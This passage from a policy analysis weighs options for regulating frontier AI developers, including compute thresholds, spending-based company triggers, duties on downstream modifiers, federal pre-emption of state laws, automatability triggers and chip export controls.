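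David Sacks opposes the lower threshold. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his argument that it would burden smaller developers and is about 100 times below the 10^27 operations of leading models. He made that comparison on 30 November, four days before Kaplan's disclosure, and it doesn't fit most of Anthropic's models, which are less than ten times above the proposed threshold. His concern about small firms is stronger. In October he warned that Anthropic's draft bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). That depends on the size test paired with the threshold. A 10^25 threshold wouldn't affect startups if the rule applied only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Without a size test, it would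 cover more startups each year as chips get cheaper.

Lowering the threshold also helps only briefly. If better methods divide the computation needed for a given ability by *g* each year, a threshold ten times lower offsets that progress for log 10 / log *g* years. That is about 2.1 years if *g* is 3, and 1.3 years if *g* is 6. Over time, capable models therefore fall below a fixed threshold as methods improve, and less wealthy firms also cross it as chips get cheaper.

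Regulators could instead measure something closer to ability. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that labs set themselves limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan welcomes shared measures but sees drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve problems and write code, so two models with the same loss could have very different abilities.

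### Regulating the company instead of the model

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose regulating the companies that build frontier models instead of trying to define which models are dangerous. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure as an illustration, and a legislature could instead count only spending on computing.

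They argue, in part, that training computation is becoming hard to define. Developers use models to generate training data, restart failed runs, and may one day let models keep learning after release. A law has to specify whether each counts. If Illinois counts the computation behind synthetic data and New York doesn't, the same model could be a frontier model in one state and not in the other, even though both statutes set the same threshold. A company's yearly spending is easier to check and changes more slowly than its methods.

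Many dangers also have little to do with any single model. A company could lose a valuable algorithm to a spy, fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its security, or run hundreds of small models together as a powerful system. Duties that apply to the whole company can address all of these dangers, as well as those from models it uses only internally.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also see a problem with thresholds based on what a model can do, which Dario Amodei now prefers. If finding a dangerous ability brings new duties, a developer has a reason not to look for one. A spending trigger avoids this, because the developer has the same duties whatever its tests find.

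The table applies three triggers to four hypothetical developers.

| Developer | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations | $1 billion a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large laboratory whose best model took 5 × 10^25 operations | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Startup that spends $150 million and trains a model with 2 × 10^26 | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Startup that spends $30 million and trains a model with 2 × 10^25 | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
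| Ten people who spend $50,000 altering an open-weight model | Unclear | Unclear | Not covered |

The spending trigger works best for the large laboratory, which has the most capable models. It also gives companies little reason to stay small, since the duties would take up very little of a $1 billion budget.

The weakness of a spending trigger is that it can miss a startup with a very large model. The startup might have one of the strongest systems in the world and no duties, and if it published the weights, anyone could alter them. An exemption keeps the cost of a rule from driving small firms away, but it leaves them as unwatched as before. A legislature could cover any company that met either the spending trigger or a compute threshold, and give the smaller ones only low-cost duties such as incident reports and whistleblower protection. Illinois does something similar with its two tiers.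 Adding the compute threshold would restore some scrutiny at modest cost, but legislators would again have to define training computation.

Enforcement abroad is another gap. A foreign company that spends $1 billion fits the definition, but an American agency can't inspect its accounts unless the company wants something from the United States.

### Duties on people who modify models

Neither kind of trigger reliably covers the downstream developers who can remove a model's safeguards. Williams and colleagues compare three ways to deal with these developers, each with a different weakness.

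A government could regulate downstream developers directly, for example by requiring them to test modified models for new dangerous abilities and to report incidents. This would bring scrutiny to the group that now gets the least. But it would also add costs for some of the smallest firms in the industry, which would reinforce the complaint that regulation favours large companies.

Narrow targeting can shrink this cost considerably. Suppose 100 of 10,000 downstream developers make a model substantially more dangerous, and a test costs $20,000. Testing everyone costs $200 million, or $2 million per dangerous modification. If regulators can pick out 500 developers who include 80 of the 100, testing costs $10 million, or $125,000 per dangerous modification found, but misses the other 20. Picking the 500 is hard because anyone who removes safeguards to misuse a model will not volunteer for a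 test.

The second option is to make the original developer responsible for building in safeguards and limiting what others may change. This keeps the paperwork with a few wealthy companies. But a developer can't foresee every modification, and the regulator may have no power to step in when the developer's precautions fail. The approach works much better for models that customers use through the developer's servers. Once someone has downloaded the weights, the developer can't enforce any limit, so a duty on open-weight models would have to apply before release. For example, the developer could be required to remove the safeguards itself and test what the model can then do.

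The third option adds no regulation. Courts or legislators would clarify when a downstream developer is liable for harm, and officials would publish voluntary guidance. This costs small firms very little, but Williams and colleagues acknowledge that it may not be enough.

One proposal is to start with guidance and duties on original developers, and turn to direct duties only where those fall short. That order seems sensible because it delays the heaviest burden on small firms until there is evidence that lighter measures have failed, but that evidence might come from a serious incident.

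### Sharing the paperwork

The cheapest way for authorities to cut duplication is to accept each other's documents. California, New York and Illinois could agree on one form for incident reports, with a first notice after 72 hours and a fuller account by day 15, and each would keep its power to investigate and impose fines. A shared audit would save more money but carry more risk, because one careless auditor could mislead every state.

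Sharing forms doesn't need an act of Congress, but it leaves each state free to add new duties. Critics who want a permanent limit on how many duties accumulate therefore call for *pre-emption*, in which federal law overrides state law.

### The dispute over pre-emption

In 2025, the House passed a provision that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing nearly all laws aimed specifically at AI. It included no federal AI rules to replace the state laws. Supporters later reduced the period to five years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision (Bullock 2025, *AI Federalism*).

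The case for pre-emption is strongest for the development of large models. Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) observe in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* that this is a national industry. A developer spends heavily on a model once, then sells much the same product everywhere, so local variation brings consumers little benefit. The federal government also has national security expertise that a state can't easily match. And, as in the tollbooth argument, a state can neglect the costs it imposes on people elsewhere.

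Frazier (2026) makes this last point on constitutional grounds in *The Obstruction Doctrine*, arguing that the Constitution forbids state laws that close off national markets, fragment a subject that needs one national rule, or impede federal initiatives, even when Congress has not acted. In his main precedent, a 1925 Supreme Court case, Washington State had refused to let a man named Buck run a bus line between Seattle and Portland because it thought the route already had enough transport. The Court struck down the law behind the refusal on the ground that it banned competition.

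The precedent fits frontier AI laws imperfectly, because Washington kept a competitor off the road, while California lets any developer sell its models as long as it publishes certain documents. Frazier's argument about national uniformity applies better, but he accepts that if a court strikes down a state law and Congress can't act, there is no rule. Even where Congress has the power to act, there could be a long period without a rule, because courts can strike down a law much faster than Congress can write one.

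Opponents of broad pre-emption rely mainly on history. According to Bullock, Congress has always divided authority over an important new technology with the states in stages, overriding narrow kinds of state law after deciding on its own policy. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 stopped states from regulating fares and routes but left alone their laws on airport zoning and lost luggage. Nobody could have worked out that division a few years after the first aeroplane flew. Bullock concedes that early state rules can lock an industry into a bad path, which is a reason for Congress to act sooner.

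State experiments also produce rules that Congress might not have tried. If Congress had set a single national rule when California acted, Illinois would probably not have added its independent audit requirement. Even failed experiments are useful because other states can avoid repeating them. Congress can learn much less if every state has to follow the same rule.

A single standard could also be a weak one. In 2014 Vermont passed a law requiring labels on genetically modified food. Less than a month after it took effect, President Obama signed a federal law that barred state labels and set a far weaker requirement. This did little harm, since experts broadly agreed that the food was no more dangerous than any other. A weak standard for AI could matter much more. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from ARI, an advocacy group that wants stricter rules, points out that no existing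 law or proposal requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks. ARI adds that each of the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around its own commitments in the past two years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged Anthropic's leaked bill not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law.

In the model of net risk, a single federal standard that displaces less activity than state rules can cut risk at covered developers by only slightly less than those rules do without raising total risk. Suppose state rules have cut risk at covered developers by 30 percent and displaced 5 percent of activity to equally capable uncovered developers, whose risk is 1.5 times the level before the rules. Total risk is then 74 percent of that level. If a federal law reduced displacement to 2 percent, it would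 have to cut risk at covered developers by at least 27.6 percent to do as well. If the uncovered developers' risk were 3 times the earlier level, a cut of 23 percent would be enough.

The case for pre-emption is also weakest where the patchwork of state laws costs small firms most. The frontier laws largely exempt small firms, so a single frontier rule would mostly save money for large laboratories. Startups complain about rules on hiring, privacy and self-driving cars, but Fu and Phillips-Robins think states have traditional advantages in regulating many such uses. In September 2025 they found that the feared chaos of conflicting state rules had not appeared. Three frontier laws have passed since, but they closely resemble each other.

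Congress has compromised between federal and state regulation before. When numerous states considered food-labelling bills in the late 1980s, it wrote tough national rules and let the states enforce them but not change them. For car emissions, it overrode every state except California, which could ask for a waiver, and manufacturers adapted to two standards. The food-label design would suit frontier AI fairly well, because developers would have one set of duties and several authorities would still check on them. Bullock suggests a federal law on transparency and whistleblowers that would replace only state laws on those subjects, which would limit the damage if the federal rules turned out badly.

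Leaving matters as they are also has a downside. In August 2026, ARI (2026) described the Trump administration as regularly preventing releases of frontier models on unspecified criteria. No change to state law would remove this pressure, but a clear federal statute could replace it.

### Letting AI do the paperwork

O'Keefe and Frazier propose lowering the cost of each duty instead of reducing the number of duties. They expect AI systems to take over much of the compliance work, including safety tests, transparency reports, incident monitoring and correspondence with regulators. A legislature could pass a rule now that takes effect only once this has happened, a condition they call an *automatability trigger*.

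Their example is a law that fines anyone who exports certain model weights without permission. It covers a model only if training it took more than $10 million of computing and the model would substantially help someone without advanced training to engineer a pathogen. Human experts now do much of the work of testing for this, which a large company can afford more easily than a small one. Under the trigger, the law would take effect one month after the Secretary of Commerce found that an automated test existed that

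- wrongly flagged no more than 1 percent of harmless models and missed no more than 1 percent of dangerous ones;
- cost no more than $10,000 per model and was available to every covered firm on fair terms;
- produced a summary that a person could easily check.

At that price, the test would add at most 0.1 percent to the cost of a model that took $10 million of computing. An inexpensive test is a more direct way than a threshold to keep a rule from burdening firms unequally, because it limits the cost for every firm rather than exempting some of them.

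When dangerous models are rare, many of the models a test flags will be safe, even if its error rate is only 1 percent. If 10 models in 1,000 are dangerous, the test will correctly flag about 10 and wrongly flag about 10 of the other 990. Human experts would then have to examine the flagged models, at a cost well above $10,000 each.

Other burdens would also remain, because AI can't guard a data centre, replace human testers where a rule requires them, or shorten a waiting period. Automation would therefore help the seller of hiring software, whose burden is largely documentation, more than a frontier developer whose main burden is delay.

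The most serious objection is that the danger may arrive before the tool. O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge this and say the choice depends on whether a legislature is more afraid of regulating too early or too late. If a model could help someone make a pathogen in June and the automated test were not ready until December, the law would have no effect for six months. The Secretary could prolong the gap by refusing to certify a working tool.

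O'Keefe and Frazier argue that a trigger gives people a reason to build the tool, because they would have a market for it. But the companies best placed to build it may be the ones the law would bind, and they could delay the law by not building it. A fixed date by which the rule starts anyway would address both problems. It would also limit the savings if the tool came late, though costs often fall after a rule begins. O'Keefe and Frazier note that the cost of complying with the Obama administration's Clean Power Plan was much lower than first estimated, largely because renewable energy became cheaper.

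The European Union offers companies help from officials instead. Its AI Act requires member states to set up *regulatory sandboxes*, in which companies develop and test a system under official supervision before selling it. Small firms and startups get priority. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, doubts that many companies will find this attractive. The rules still apply in full inside the sandbox, and a product isn't presumed to comply because its developer completed the program. Earlier sandboxes for financial technology were associated with more venture investment, but sandboxes take a lot of officials' time and help only the firms admitted to them. If national authorities interpret the Act differently in their sandboxes, companies may seek out the most lenient one, which would be a small case of displacement within the EU.

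### Making escape harder

Governments can also regulate the places where displaced work might go. Developers can't avoid rules on selling models just by moving abroad, but these rules work poorly for open-weight models because users can download them without buying anything. A government could place legal duties on the cloud companies that run open-weight models for paying customers. That would reach many businesses, but not someone running a model on a private server.

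Controls on computing power affect developers who don't need Western customers. Since 19 November 2026, an American rule has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The Business Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to Nvidia chips in overseas data centres.

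Less frequent releases would increase a laboratory's average lag behind the frontier. If its model is *L* months behind at release and the next one follows *g* months later, the laboratory is on average *L* + *g*/2 months behind. With a lag of four months at release, doubling the gap between releases from 6 to 12 months raises the average from 7 months to 10. Models released less often might also be further behind at release. The effect on what users can download would be smaller if other laboratories released strong open models in between, but the rule applies to those laboratories too.

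A longer lag makes displaced work less capable and gives defenders more time to repair software. It does not make any developer more careful or affect models people have already downloaded.

The main argument against such controls is that they push rivals to build their own supply. A Chinese laboratory that can't rent Nvidia chips has more reason to buy from domestic manufacturers such as Huawei, which can use the extra revenue to develop better chips. If those manufacturers catch up, the United States will lose its leverage and some scrutiny, since an American agency can demand records from a foreign data centre that depends on American chips but not from a Chinese one that uses Chinese chips. The strength of this argument depends on how much the rule speeds up an effort China was already making for other reasons, and nobody has a good estimate of that.

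Anthropic's disclosure also weakens the case for these controls. If leading models need less than 10^26 operations, a foreign laboratory with the right methods needs fewer chips to match them, and a smaller cluster is easier to hide. backslashN draws this conclusion about proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters. But besides the final training run, a laboratory needs chips to run the experiments that lead to better methods and to serve its customers, and McCandlish still considers computing power an important foundation of AI research. Chip controls can therefore slow a rival's research even if they can't stop the rival from training any particular model.
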